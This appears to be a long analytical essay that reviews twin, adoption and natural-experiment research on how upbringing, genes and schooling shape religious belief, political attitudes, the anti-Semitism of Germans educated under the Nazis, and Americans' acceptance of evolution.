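At each age, about 85% of the Minnesota twins called themselves Christian. The share who said they had no religion rose only from 2.6% at 14 to 8.6% at 25. Over the same ages, the average religiousness score fell from 16.0 to 13.9 out of 32. Many young women seem to have kept calling themselves Christian while practising their religion less.

A devout Lutheran and an equally devout Catholic would get the same score on the nine questions, so the heritability of religiousness doesn't explain why one woman is Lutheran and the other Catholic. A child temperamentally inclined to religion will usually express it in the church she knows, which depends on where and with whom she grows up. Minnesota is a mostly Christian state, though, so the stable 85% could be due as much to the twins' adult neighbours as to their parents.

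Twin studies of politics show a similar split. *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) compared identical and fraternal twins in a large American sample and added findings from Australia. Genes played an important part in people's political attitudes but a smaller part in which party they identified with. Later research found that the strength of a person's attachment to a party is strongly heritable, whichever party it is.

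A child has to hear from someone the false claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old, and in this respect believing it is more like having a religious affiliation than a level of devotion. Upbringing could determine which claim of this kind a person believes, while genes influence how firmly they believe it. None of the nine questions was about doctrine, so the high heritability of religiousness does not show that people readily give up the doctrines they learned as children.

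### Political attitudes by age

Political attitudes follow much the same course as religiousness. Hatemi and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found that family and other shared influences were important in adolescence. As young people left their parents' homes in early adulthood, genetic influence became important and the family's influence diminished. The researchers noted that this partly fits the impressionable-years model.

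*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 12,000 pairs of twins, which attributed 40% of the variation in political attitudes to genes, 18% to the shared environment and 42% to everything else. The effect of the shared environment is larger than 18% may suggest, because shares of variation are squared quantities. The square root of 0.18 is about 0.42, so in the twin model, someone whose shared environment is one standard deviation more conservative than average is expected to be 0.42 standard deviations more conservative than average. The equivalent figure for genes is 0.63.

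More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the attitude. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025) covers twins, their parents and their other siblings. The twins were in three groups with average ages of 15, 21 and 27, according to PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently*. Right-wing authoritarianism combines deference to authority, attachment to convention and hostility towards people who break the rules. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. The total genetic contribution to the two was about the same, but parents also passed on authoritarianism through the environment, while their environmental influence on social dominance was negligible.

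The differences in authoritarianism widened with age because of surroundings that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings. The researchers had expected them to widen because young adults choose surroundings that suit their genes. Twins go through school and adolescence together, so they may encounter the same teachers, friends and political events at the same age. These would be environmental influences on belief that parents do not control.

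### Adopted children

Adoption studies test the effect of upbringing more directly. *Like parent, like child*, a study of voting in Sweden, explains the reasoning. If adopted children resemble the birth parents who did not raise them, something passed on before birth is responsible. If they resemble their adoptive parents, the likely cause is upbringing. These inferences hold only if adoption agencies do not match children to parents who resemble their birth families.

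The richest data on adult beliefs come from the MCTFR's *Sibling Interaction and Behavior Study (SIBS)*, which recruited 409 adoptive and 208 non-adoptive families in and around Minnesota. All the adopted children joined their families before the age of two, at about five months on average. Most were born in South Korea, and their adoptive parents had little information that could have guided their choice of child. Edwards and colleagues report that family characteristics did not predict the Korean-born children's genetic scores, as expected if placement was close to random, but did predict the scores of the smaller group of adoptees of European descent, whose placement was therefore less random.

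*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 394 of these families, collected after the children had passed 30. It covers seven attitudes, including authoritarianism, egalitarianism, religiousness and views on social and economic policy. For most of them, mothers and fathers each influenced their children through both genes and environment. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism. The parental environment had its largest effects on egalitarianism and political orientation (where people place themselves between conservative and liberal).

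These adoptees had been adults for more than ten years and still resembled the people who raised them, despite not being genetically related to them. Upbringing can therefore have lasting effects on belief. However, their adult surroundings could also sustain the resemblance, for instance if they still lived near their adoptive parents.

In one adoption study, by contrast, growing up with clever parents made almost no difference to the adult intelligence test scores of children who did not inherit their genes. *The heritability of IQ from an adoption study* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) reports results from adoptive and biological families with children of about the same age. Heritability was 42%, and the environmental effect of the parents' own IQs accounted for about 1% of the variation, with an upper limit of 2%.

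Swedish registers record both birth and adoptive parents. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, found that adoptees were more likely to stand for political office if their adoptive parents had, and also if their birth parents had, with effects of roughly equal size. For voting, adoptive parents had about twice as much influence as birth parents. The adoptive parents' influence was strongest at age 18, and the birth parents' at 50. In the much smaller Minnesota sample, adoptive parents' voting did not clearly predict their children's, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Voting and standing for office are habits rather than beliefs, but they follow a similar pattern with age.

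### Whether parents and peers matter much

Some people conclude from this research that parents and peers have little long-term effect. They think children choose friends, books and media that suit their own temperaments, and that genes and chance mostly determine what kind of adults they become. They therefore think parents need not worry much about which ideas their children hear.

The view that being brought up by the same parents does little to make children alike began with studies of personality. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* describes how Loehlin and Nichols found that the environment accounts for at least half of the differences in personality, but that almost all of this effect comes from environments that twins in the same home do not share. The IQ results from adoptive families also fit this view.

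Beliefs fit this pattern less well, since the shared environment accounts for 18% of the variation in political attitudes in the pooled twin data, and the adoption study found a lasting effect from parents specifically. But data from a large sample of American twins, siblings and parents suggest that parents have only a minor non-genetic effect on attitudes to abortion and gay rights. These are social issues, and the adoption study also found its strongest genetic effects on social liberalism. Parents seem to have more influence on their children's position on the left-right spectrum than on these issues.

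Some parents also fail to get their views across. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* reports research by Pete Hatemi of Penn State, who criticises earlier studies for treating any similarity between parents and children as evidence that the parents passed on their values. If parents have only a small effect in ordinary families, this may be partly because their messages are mixed or half-heard. In a community where parents, teachers and neighbours all repeat the same doctrine, few children could be mistaken about what their parents believe.

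The claim about peers goes beyond what these methods can test. The influence of friends the twins have in common counts as shared environment, and the influence of friends only one twin has counts as "everything else", the largest category for political attitudes. Friends' influence can also count as genetic. Suppose a boy with an argumentative temperament joins a debating club, meets atheists there and loses his faith. If identical twins both do this more often than fraternal twins do, the calculation will attribute the loss of faith to genes, even though the atheists' arguments changed the boys' minds. Heritability can therefore be high even if criticism has a large effect on people who seek it out.

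### Why sheltered families may differ

Heritability and shared-environment figures describe one population at one time. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Genetic influence on political interest is stronger in high-income families*, reports that genes influenced political interest more among adolescents from wealthier homes. A Finnish study found that genetic and environmental effects on religiousness differed between urban and rural areas. The Minnesota twins were over 95% white, mostly Christian and broadly typical of their state, so probably few of them grew up in anything like a Hasidic neighbourhood.

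Suppose a religiousness scale has a standard deviation of 10 points in ordinary families, and so a variance of 100. If genes account for 40 units of that variance, the family environment for 30 and everything else for 30, the family environment's share is 30%.

In a closed community all the families live by the same rules and send their children to similar schools, so homes differ much less. If the variance from the family environment falls to 3 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 73. The family's share falls to about 4%, and the genetic share rises to 55%. A researcher who studied twins only within that community would find that upbringing explains little of the difference between its members, even if upbringing was the reason that nearly everyone there was devout.

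Studying the whole country would not solve the problem if closed communities are rare, because a practice can have a huge effect on the few children who experience it and still barely change the national estimate. Suppose that growing up in a closed community raises a person's score by 20 points, an enormous effect, and that 1% of people do so. The difference between the two groups adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 20² ≈ 4 units of variance. The family's share of the variance rises only from 30% to about 33%, well within the margin of error of any twin study that Koenig and her colleagues ran.

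Sheltering may also limit genetic influence on religiousness. Koenig and colleagues suggest that this influence grows after people leave home because they are freer to act on their own inclinations and choose surroundings that suit them. An Amish 20-year-old who marries within the church and works on a neighbour's farm has far less of that freedom. A sceptical one may only doubt in private, while someone with the same temperament raised in Minneapolis would have stopped going to church at 18. If so, the family's influence would fade more slowly after adolescence in closed communities than it did among the Minnesota twins. Testing this would require following twins or adoptees from both sheltered and unsheltered homes into their thirties and asking them about doctrine as well as churchgoing.

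## Germans who went to school under the Nazi regime

A change of regime can show the effect of teaching that reaches every child in a country, which twin studies can't. The Nazi regime taught its racial doctrine to nearly all German children between 1933 and 1945, and then it collapsed. The regime, rather than parents, chose the teaching, so differences between families that shelter their children and those that don't matter less here than among the Amish. The doctrine was also false, so this case avoids the problem of deciding which religious beliefs are mistaken.

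The main study is *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, by the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2015). They asked whether people who grew up under the regime were still more hostile to Jews than other Germans half a century after it fell.

### Schools and the Hitler Youth

Teachers covered race in every subject, not only in biology. In *Taught to hate*, a summary of their research, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) quote a mathematics exercise that called Jews "aliens", gave their number as 499,682 in a population of 66,060,000, and asked for the percentage. The answer is about 0.76%, so many pupils probably knew no Jews well enough to check what their teachers told them. According to The Insider, teachers had to join a Nazi league, and officials in Berlin took over from local school boards. Kurt Heindorf, a pupil at the time, recalled that Hitler "was like a god."

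Boys joined the Jungvolk at 10 and the Hitler Youth proper at 14, and girls had their own organisations. The regime banned all other youth groups in 1933 and by 1936 required "Aryan" children to join its own (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper on the same surveys). The official handbook for instructing the Hitler Youth devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. The government also controlled newspapers, radio and film. Children therefore heard no public criticism of the doctrine, and they had learned to distrust the people it attacked. Only relatives and friends could offer another view, and doing so was risky.

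After 1945 this environment was nearly reversed. The occupying Allies took control of newspapers and school curricula and dismissed or imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people. They made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about them. Anti-Semitism went from state policy to public taboo. The children of the 1930s saw strong evidence against what they had learned, most of them before they were 20.

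### The surveys

Voigtländer and Voth used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of ALLBUS, Germany's general social survey. They kept only people whose parents and grandparents were German, which left about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. Both rounds included seven questions about Jews, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Four covered whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, exploit their status as victims for gain, and should have equal rights. The other three covered whether the respondent feels ashamed of German crimes against Jews, and how the respondent would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family. Voigtländer and Voth recoded the answers so that 7 was always the most anti-Semitic.

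The researchers then built two measures. The broad one is the average of a person's seven answers. A quarter of Germans scored 4 or more on it, which the researchers describe as mildly or strongly negative. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, and about half of respondents chose it for the questions about neighbours and marriage, some of these people may have been close to indifferent.

The other, much stricter measure defines a "committed anti-Semite" as someone who answered 6 or 7 on each of three questions, about Jews' influence, their blame for their own persecution, and their exploiting victimhood. The survey asked these three questions only about Jews, but asked some of the others about Turks and other minorities too. About 4% of respondents met this standard. Nearly half of the towns had none, while in one town in ten they made up 15% or more. But the average town had only about 20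 respondents, so three people could make up 15%.

### Differences between birth cohorts

About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, almost three times the rate among people born after 1950 and more than double the rate among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Voigtländer and Voth used regressions to control for sex, education, town size, the share of foreigners in the town, residence in the former Soviet zone, and how people judged the economy. With these controls, the rate in the 1930s cohort was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6% rate in all other cohorts.

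| People compared | Gap in share of committed anti-Semites | Gap in average score (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39 and everyone else | 5.8 points | 0.35 |
| Born 1930–39 and others born before 1950 | 3.9 points | 0.20 |
| Born 1920–39 and everyone else | 4.4 points | 0.37 |

The gap shrinks when the comparison leaves out people born after 1950, because each later generation of Germans has tended to be less anti-Semitic than the one before. The remaining 3.9 points are a better estimate of what was specific to the 1930s cohort. People born in the 1930s made up about 17% of the sample, or some 800 respondents, so the 10% figure represents only about 80 people. The result is still too large to be plausibly due to sampling error.

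The earlier working paper does not show the same sharp peak. It groups people into decades centred on 1920, 1930 and 1940, and about 7% of each group were committed anti-Semites. Two of these groups mix people born in the 1930s with people born in other decades, which would blur a peak. But the group centred on 1920 contains nobody born in the 1930s, and its rate was also about 7%. The peak in the later paper therefore depends partly on where the researchers drew the boundaries between decades, though the general finding that people who were young under the regime are more anti-Semitic than those born later does not depend on those boundaries.

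People born in the 1920s scored higher than other cohorts on the broad measure, but only the women among them were also more likely to be committed anti-Semites. One would expect the men to be at least as extreme as those born in the 1930s, because they spent more of their youth under the regime. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men were more likely to have died. Many had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, which suffered especially heavy losses. Fewer men of that generation survived to enter the sample in places with more anti-Semitic activity between the wars, such as attacks on synagogues and letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

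This explanation fits the difference between men and women, but the researchers needed it only because the men's results did not match the women's. The evidence for it is also indirect. It describes places, because nobody knows what the missing men believed.

The 1930s result is also surprising because most of this cohort reached the impressionable years only after the regime had fallen. Someone born in 1930 was 15 when the war ended, and someone born in 1939 was about 6 and had barely started school. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children show ethnic prejudice before they start school. They also cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose to a high rank in the Hitler Youth and described how he and other five- and six-year-olds absorbed nationalist teaching. If they are right, early childhood matters more than the American voting research suggests. But something in the cohort's teenage years,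 after 1945, may also have produced part of the gap.

### Where the teaching had most effect

Parties whose whole programme was hostility to Jews stood in German national elections from the 1890s. They never won a large share of the national vote, but in some districts they took more than 40%. Voigtländer and Voth averaged each area's vote for these parties over the six elections from 1890 to 1912. About a century later, a little over 2% of people of all ages were committed anti-Semites in the third of areas with the lowest support, compared with nearly 8% in the third with the highest.

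The teaching also seems to have worked better in the second kind of place. In the regression with full controls, the extra share of committed anti-Semites among people born in the 1930s, compared with other cohorts in the same town, is roughly:

extra share (in percentage points) = 4.3 + 0.4 × (vote for anti-Semitic parties, in %)

The 1930s cohort was 4.3 points above other cohorts in towns that had given anti-Semitic parties no votes, and 8.3 points above in towns that had given them 10%. The gap therefore grew by about 0.4 points for each percentage point of the vote, though this estimate is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 to about 0.7. Among other cohorts, a 10% vote adds less than half a point. The 4.3-point gap suggests that the regime made some converts even in places with no record of voting for such parties, but the calculation also counts places where no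 anti-Semitic candidate stood as having cast no anti-Semitic votes.

By contrast, the gap between people born from 1920 to 1939 and others was smaller in towns where the left had been strong. Voigtländer and Voth's working paper measured the left's strength by the vote for the Social Democrats and Communists in the 1920s. In a town with the average left-wing vote, 17%, people born in those years scored about 0.36 points higher than others on the broad measure. Where the left had won 35%, the highest share in the data, the gap was only about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

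The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. But the oldest members of the 1930s cohort were three when Hitler took power, and the voters of 1890 to 1912 were mostly of their grandparents' generation, so the prejudice that the schools built on must have been that of the adults around the children. Depending on the town, a boy might come home from school to a father who agreed with the teacher, or to one who objected or at least kept quiet. Heck wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist," and added that few were.

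This is some of the best evidence that criticism during childhood makes a difference, since state schools and youth groups were much the same everywhere while the adults varied. But the researchers observed how towns had voted, not what parents said at home, and left-wing towns also differed from conservative ones in class and religion.

Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether more propaganda meant more anti-Semitism, using the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per head in each town. None of these predicted any additional rise among the cohorts who grew up under the regime, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude a large effect. The researchers conclude by elimination that schools and youth organisations, which reached everyone, were probably responsible. No German region kept its old schools, so there is no comparison group of children who experienced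 the radio and the war but not Nazi schooling.

### After the regime fell

Voth told the Associated Press that the schooling's influence was striking because "it doesn't go away afterward," as quoted in The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic*. Some of the people in the 1996 survey had lived under democratic government for nearly fifty years. Among committed anti-Semites, the belief that Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution was entrenched, since it had persisted despite the public exposure of the Holocaust.

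However, their surroundings changed less than official policy did. In Bavaria in 1951, 94% of judges and prosecutors were former Nazis. More than a third of Germans in the 1950s thought it would be better to have no Jews in the country. Someone who kept quiet about such views in public could easily have found people who shared them at home or at work.

The occupying powers also re-educated Germans differently. The Americans investigated a large part of the population and often punished minor offenders before major ones, and support for the process among Germans in their zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. The British concentrated on senior Nazis. In the 1996 and 2006 surveys, 6.7% of people in the former American zone were committed anti-Semites, compared with 3.9% in the British zone, 3.0% in the Soviet zone and 7.6% in the French zone. Voigtländer and Voth think heavy-handed treatment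 caused resentment that preserved the old attitudes. They found a similar difference when they compared only towns within 100 km of the border between the American and British zones.

If that is right, the way criticism is delivered can affect whether people accept it. But the American zone included Bavaria, which differed from northern Germany in religion and politics long before the war. The researchers allowed for how each town voted between 1890 and 1933, though votes capture only part of such differences.

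Anti-Semitism was also more common among younger people in the towns where the 1930s cohort was most extreme. This held for people born after 1945, 1955, 1965 and even 1975. It remained true after the researchers allowed for the earlier votes, so they describe it as an "echo effect" of the indoctrination. Parents and grandparents may have passed on what they learned in the 1930s. Or something else about these towns, which the earlier votes measure badly, could have made every generation there more anti-Semitic.

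Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They re-examined two related studies that Voth and Voigtländer had worked on, including one that linked Nazi votes to medieval massacres of Jews. In the original analysis, the Nazis' 1928 vote share was 1.4 percentage points higher in towns that had a massacre in the fourteenth century. Guinnane and Hoffman found that this difference depended on a few unusual towns. Fourteen of the 16 towns that fitted the statistical model worst were in Bavaria. When they used a method that gives such towns less weight, the difference fell to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a better explanation.

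Their paper does not discuss the 2015 study. Its criticism applies much more to the claims about places, including the amplification and the echo, than to the comparison between birth cohorts. The claims about places also have a simpler problem. The survey recorded where people lived when they answered, but many respondents must have grown up elsewhere, since more than 10 million Germans had fled the eastern territories at the end of the war. Random movement would usually weaken the measured link between a town's past and its present, so the true link may be stronger than the estimates. Selective movement, such as liberal young people leaving for Hamburg, could make the link look stronger than it is.

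### Other explanations for the gap between cohorts

Germans born in the 1930s may be more anti-Semitic partly because of their age when surveyed. They were between 56 and 76 when they answered the ALLBUS questions. *Antisemitism in East and West Germany*, by Bergmann, Heyder and colleagues, combined 19 surveys from 1991 to 2021 and used a model that tries to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth cohort. Agreement with anti-Semitic statements fell with age until the mid-50s and rose afterwards.

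Ageing probably does not account for all of the difference. Bergmann and colleagues also found that generations born before the division of Germany were more likely to agree with the statements at any given age, which supports Voigtländer and Voth in general terms. But they put everyone born between 1887 and 1938 into one generation, so they cannot show whether people who were children under Hitler differ from people who were already adults. The 2012 working paper makes that comparison. After allowing for age, right-wing views and general hostility to foreigners, people born before 1920 scored no higher on the broad measure than people born after 1959, while those born between 1920 and 1939 scored 0.13 to 0.16 points higher. The gap is small, but it is hard to attribute to ageing because the oldest group does not show it.

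Differences in candour could matter as well. Bergmann and colleagues found that people agreed with anti-Semitic statements less often when an interviewer took part than when they filled in a form alone. Germans who went to school after the war learned early that such opinions were unacceptable, and they may be better at concealing them than those who went to school under the Nazis.

Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger, the loss of fathers and, in many cases, flight from the east. Voigtländer and Voth found that neither the amount of rubble in a town nor the share of its homes destroyed was related to later anti-Semitism. Nobody has tested the other hardships in the same way. The persecution of Jews also changed the lives of children who were not Jewish. *Learning to Participate in Politics* (2017) compared regions and birth cohorts affected to different degrees by the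 expulsion of Jewish professionals, and found lasting damage to the political attitudes of Germans who had been in their impressionable years at the time. A child could therefore have been affected by losing a good doctor or teacher as well as by what the remaining teachers said.

None of these experiences explains very well why the gap appears on questions specifically about Jews and is larger where adults already disliked Jews, but Nazi teaching does. There is fairly strong evidence that this teaching had lasting effects, but much weaker evidence that schools in particular were responsible.

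### The other nine in ten

About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites when surveyed. Perhaps four in every 100 would have held such views even without a Nazi childhood, and about six more held them because of it or because of something else about their generation. That increase is small given that the state controlled the schools, the youth groups and the press.

The strict definition misses some of the effect, since a person could resent having a Jewish neighbour, or believe that Jews have too much influence, without meeting it. But the broad measure does not suggest that Nazi-era beliefs persisted widely either. The 1930s cohort averaged about 3.5 out of 7, on the tolerant side of the midpoint, and was about a third of a standard deviation more antisemitic than everyone else.

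These figures don't show how many people kept their childhood beliefs, because no survey recorded what the same people believed in 1945. A figure of 10% fifty years later would mean that at most a quarter of the committed anti-Semites had kept the belief if they made up 40% of the group in 1945, and at most one in nine if they made up 90%. Many children may never have believed the lessons, and others may have stopped believing them when people in authority began to say the opposite. Either way, after a childhood without public criticism of these beliefs, most could still accept a different view, or at least give different answers.

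The study did not measure cognitive ability, so it is unknown whether cleverer children were more likely to resist Nazi doctrine. Education is the nearest substitute. In the working paper, people who had finished academic secondary school and then university scored about 0.7 points lower on the broad measure than people who had done neither, twice the gap between the 1930s cohort and everyone else. But the researchers used education only as a control, so that they could fairly compare cohorts with different amounts of schooling. Finding out whether educated people born in the 1930s resisted the doctrine better than their less educated classmates would require comparing the gap between cohorts separately at each level of education.

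Comparing Germans of this generation by education would not show much about the role of intelligence. Researchers still disagree about whether education makes people more tolerant or whether people from tolerant backgrounds stay in education longer (Kratz 2025, *Rising Educational Divides in Attitudes*). Education is a particularly poor guide to ability for children whose schooling the war interrupted, and many who would have done well on an ability test probably never reached university.

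## American schools that taught evolution and schools that left it out

Some American children learn at home and in church that God created human beings in their present form, and a biology teacher may be the first adult to tell them otherwise. In Nazi Germany, by contrast, children learned a false doctrine at school, and only adults outside it could contradict their teachers. How thoroughly American schools teach evolution has varied by state and year, so researchers can test whether hearing the case for it at about 14 changes what people believe as adults.

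The economist Benjamin Arold ran this test. The figures below come from his 2022 working paper, *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*. The final version in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, Arold (2024), has the same three main results: pupils who were taught more about evolution at school knew more about it, were more likely to accept it as adults, and were more likely to work in the life sciences.

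### How states came to differ

In 2015, 98% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science agreed that humans have evolved, compared with 65% of American adults. Schools have been slower than scientists to accept evolution. Only a quarter of the biology textbooks published between 1900 and 1919 contained anything about it, and in 1925 a Tennessee court convicted the teacher John Scopes of breaking a state ban on teaching it. The Supreme Court ruled such bans unconstitutional in 1968, and in 1987 it struck down laws that required equal time for creationism.

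Public schools can no longer teach creationism, but they can teach evolution thinly or dwell on supposed weaknesses in the theory. Each state's science standards list what public school pupils should know by each grade, and textbooks and state exams tend to follow them. In a 2007 survey, 88% of public high school biology teachers agreed that they focused heavily on the standards when teaching evolution. Private schools do not have to follow the standards.

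State boards of education vote on the standards, often after years of argument. In 2008 Florida's board voted 4 to 3 for standards that covered evolution fully, replacing ones that never used the word. The standards passed only because the drafters changed "evolution" to "the scientific theory of evolution" hours before the vote. In Texas, former board chairman Don McLeroy, who did not believe in evolution, wanted schools to teach its "strengths and weaknesses." The board rejected that wording and a second version by 8 to 7, then in 2009 passed a subtler one that left out the age of the universe. In Kansas, as *An In-Class Discussion Activity on the Nature of Science and Intelligent Design* (2007) recounts, the board rewrote the standards against evolution in 1999 and again in 2005, and voters removed the conservative majority after each rewrite.

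### Comparing neighbouring year groups

Arold measured coverage with a score that other researchers had given to each state's standards in 2000 and 2009. The score runs from 0, for no coverage or a creationist treatment, to 1, for very thorough coverage. It depends on whether the standards use the word "evolution", how well they cover the evolution of living things, humans, the Earth and the universe, and whether they avoid creationist language. Between the two dates, 22 states, counting the District of Columbia as one, raised their scores and 15 lowered them.

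Arold compared people who started high school in the same state shortly before and after a change. Most students study evolution in their first year of high school, so someone who started a year before the change would usually have missed it.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that 50% of Floridians who started high school just before 2008 accept human evolution, and 68% of those who started just after. Over the same years, acceptance rises from 55% to 58% in states that did not change their standards. Florida's rise is 18 points, but 3 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 15. Florida's score rose by 0.75, from 0.16 to 0.91, so the effect of going from 0 to 1 would be 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 points.

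Arold's model makes this comparison for all the states at once:

outcome = β × coverage score + state + year of starting high school + year of survey + personal characteristics

The "state" term removes lasting differences between states, and the two terms for year remove national trends. β is then the effect of full coverage compared with none.

As in other studies of reforms, something else could have changed at the same time. Arold argues that although a state's decision to reform reflects its politics, the exact year is close to random because it depends on election calendars, board members' terms (up to nine years in West Virginia), and how long the drafting takes. Neither the Florida nor the Texas reform followed a change of governing party.

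The scores are a rough measure of what pupils were taught. Arold had the scores for 2000 and 2009 and the date of the last change between them, which in Kansas was 2007. Kansans who started high school in 2003 are therefore counted as having no evolution in their standards, although the board had restored the scientific version by then. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller. When Arold kept only the states that had changed their standards once, the estimated effect on adult belief rose from 33 to 39 points.

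### Knowledge at 18 and belief in adulthood

Arold measured knowledge with a national science test that 15,520 public school pupils took in their last year of high school. On average they answered 32% of the evolution questions correctly. Full coverage of evolution raised that share by 5.8 percentage points compared with no coverage.

Arold measured belief with the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey that has included a question about evolution since 2006. The sample was 1,801 adults. Most were asked whether it is true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and about a tenth were asked the same about elephants. Overall, 58% answered "true". The survey records where people lived at 16, so Arold could match them to the standards of the state where they probably went to school. Full coverage of evolution in those standards raised acceptance by 33.3 percentage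 points compared with no coverage.

The gain in belief is much larger than the gain in knowledge, perhaps partly because the test questions were hard. Many pupils may also have accepted evolution on their teacher's authority without learning to explain it. That would fit the research on testimony, and it would mean school changed whom they trusted on this question more than how they reasoned about it.

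The true effect on belief could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 points. The estimate also depends on the model. It is 20.5 points, and not statistically significant, without adjusting for personal characteristics, and 62.5 points when each state has its own time trend. Every estimate is positive, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Lowering coverage of evolution had a clearer effect than raising it, which is surprising because most of the cuts were tiny. Arold estimated the two effects separately, using a method designed for reforms that happen at different times. Acceptance of evolution fell by 27.4 points in states that lowered their scores. It rose by 19.8 points in states that raised them, but that rise could be due to chance.

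"Adulthood" here mostly means the twenties. The survey answers date from 2006 to 2016, and every change in score larger than 0.25 came in 2004 or later. Someone who started high school at 14 in 2004 was about 26 in 2016. Young adults who had missed evolution at school did not catch up within a few years, even though they were free to use books and the internet. The results do not show whether the effect lasts for fifty years, as some effects of Nazi schooling seem to have done.

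Full coverage of evolution also raised the share of people working in the life sciences by 0.035 percentage points, an increase equal to about a quarter of the 0.15% share working in the field.

### The persuasion rate

Arold also expresses the result as a persuasion rate, which is meant to show what share of the people who could have changed their minds did so. The calculation has two steps:

1. If 58% of the sample accept evolution, 42% do not.
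2. Full coverage adds 33.3 points, and 33.3 ÷ 42 = 0.79, or 79%.

It would be easy to read this as saying that a good biology course converts four creationists in five. But the 42% includes people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer, and they may have had no creationist belief to lose. (The 33-point effect itself largely holds when Arold leaves out the people who answered "don't know".)

The 42% also comes from people who had already been taught some evolution, since their average coverage score was 0.63. A persuasion rate ideally starts from people who have not heard the message. If the effect rises in a straight line with the score, as Arold's main model assumes, acceptance with no coverage would be 58 − 0.63 × 33.3 ≈ 37%. The other 63% would not accept evolution, so the persuasion rate would be 33.3 ÷ 63, or about 53%. Arold avoided this kind of calculation because nearly everyone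 had some coverage before the reforms, and because people who studied before and after them differ in other ways.

Even 53% is high compared with most of the rates in the studies Arold cites on the persuasive effect of news media, which range from 3% to 65%. But those studies mostly measured the effect of changes that actually happened, whereas hardly any state went from no coverage of evolution to full coverage. Kansas came closest, with a rise of 0.96. Among the 22 states where coverage rose, the average rise was about 0.36, which would add about 12 percentage points to acceptance of evolution. The average cut was about 0.13, which would subtract about 4 points, and eight of the 15 cuts were 0.07 or less. Arold estimates that if every state adopted very thorough standards, acceptance would rise by about a fifth, from 58% to roughly 70%.

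### Ruling out other causes

A state might expand evolution teaching just as its young people are, for other reasons, becoming more interested in science or less religious. Those changes would then look like effects of the reform. Arold checked for this with placebo tests, looking for effects where the reform should have had none.

Knowledge of other scientific topics, such as climate, energy and reproduction, did not change. In the adult survey, neither political attitudes nor answers to nine other science questions changed. One of the nine was about the universe. Fuller coverage did not raise the share of adults who answered it correctly, even though the coverage score includes cosmology and adults who accept evolution are much more likely to get the question right. The lessons seem to have changed one belief but not people's general outlook on science.

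In another test, Arold shuffled the reform dates among the reforming states 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. For both knowledge and belief, the real dates gave a larger effect than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

These results are consistent with *Science Standards, Science Achievement, and Attitudes About Evolution* (Belin and Kisida, 2014), which found no relationship between the quality of a state's science standards and its pupils' achievement in science. Achievement covers the whole subject, and the gains Arold found were confined to evolution.

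The 2007 teachers' survey suggests that the standards took effect by giving pupils more hours of evolution from much the same teachers. Teachers in states with full coverage were 33 percentage points more likely to spend at least five class hours a year on evolution than similar teachers in states with none. They were not clearly more likely to tell pupils that scientists agree about it. This evidence is weaker because it compares different states in a single year.

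Not all teachers accepted evolution, so even pupils in states with excellent standards might have learned it from someone who doubted it. In *The Costs of Canceling Darwin* (2022), an article about the same research, Arold cites a finding that only 51% of biology teachers presented evolution as the scientific consensus in 2007. By 2019 the share was 67%.

### The effect by religious upbringing

The survey asked people which religion they grew up in. Mainline Protestants belong to older and mostly more liberal churches, such as the Episcopal Church, while Evangelicals put more weight on conversion and the authority of the Bible. The second column of the table compares each group's acceptance of evolution with that of people who grew up without a religion, after adjusting for factors such as race and parents' education. The third column shows the effect of full coverage of evolution compared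 with none.

| Upbringing | People | Acceptance compared with no religion | Gain from full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainline Protestant | 677 | 12 points lower | 44.6 points |
| Evangelical | 171 | 29 points lower | 17.6 points |
| Catholic | 579 | about the same | 17.6 points |

The lower acceptance of evolution among people from Evangelical and mainline Protestant homes is statistically significant, but the differences in how much each group gained are much less certain. Arold reports only one as significant: the 244 people who grew up without a religion gained less than those who grew up as mainline Protestants. The data do not establish that people from Evangelical homes gained less than people from mainline ones, although the estimates are 27 points apart. The sample included only 171 people from Evangelical homes, or about three or four per state.

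Still, the pattern makes sense. Most people who grow up without a religion accept evolution, so lessons change few of their minds. A child from a mainline home may have heard little about evolution, or only vague doubts, and then a full biology course could be decisive. A child from an Evangelical home is more likely to have heard before taking biology that biologists are wrong about human origins. In the terms used earlier, many of the mainline children may have been in an epistemic bubble, and more of the Evangelical children in an echo chamber.

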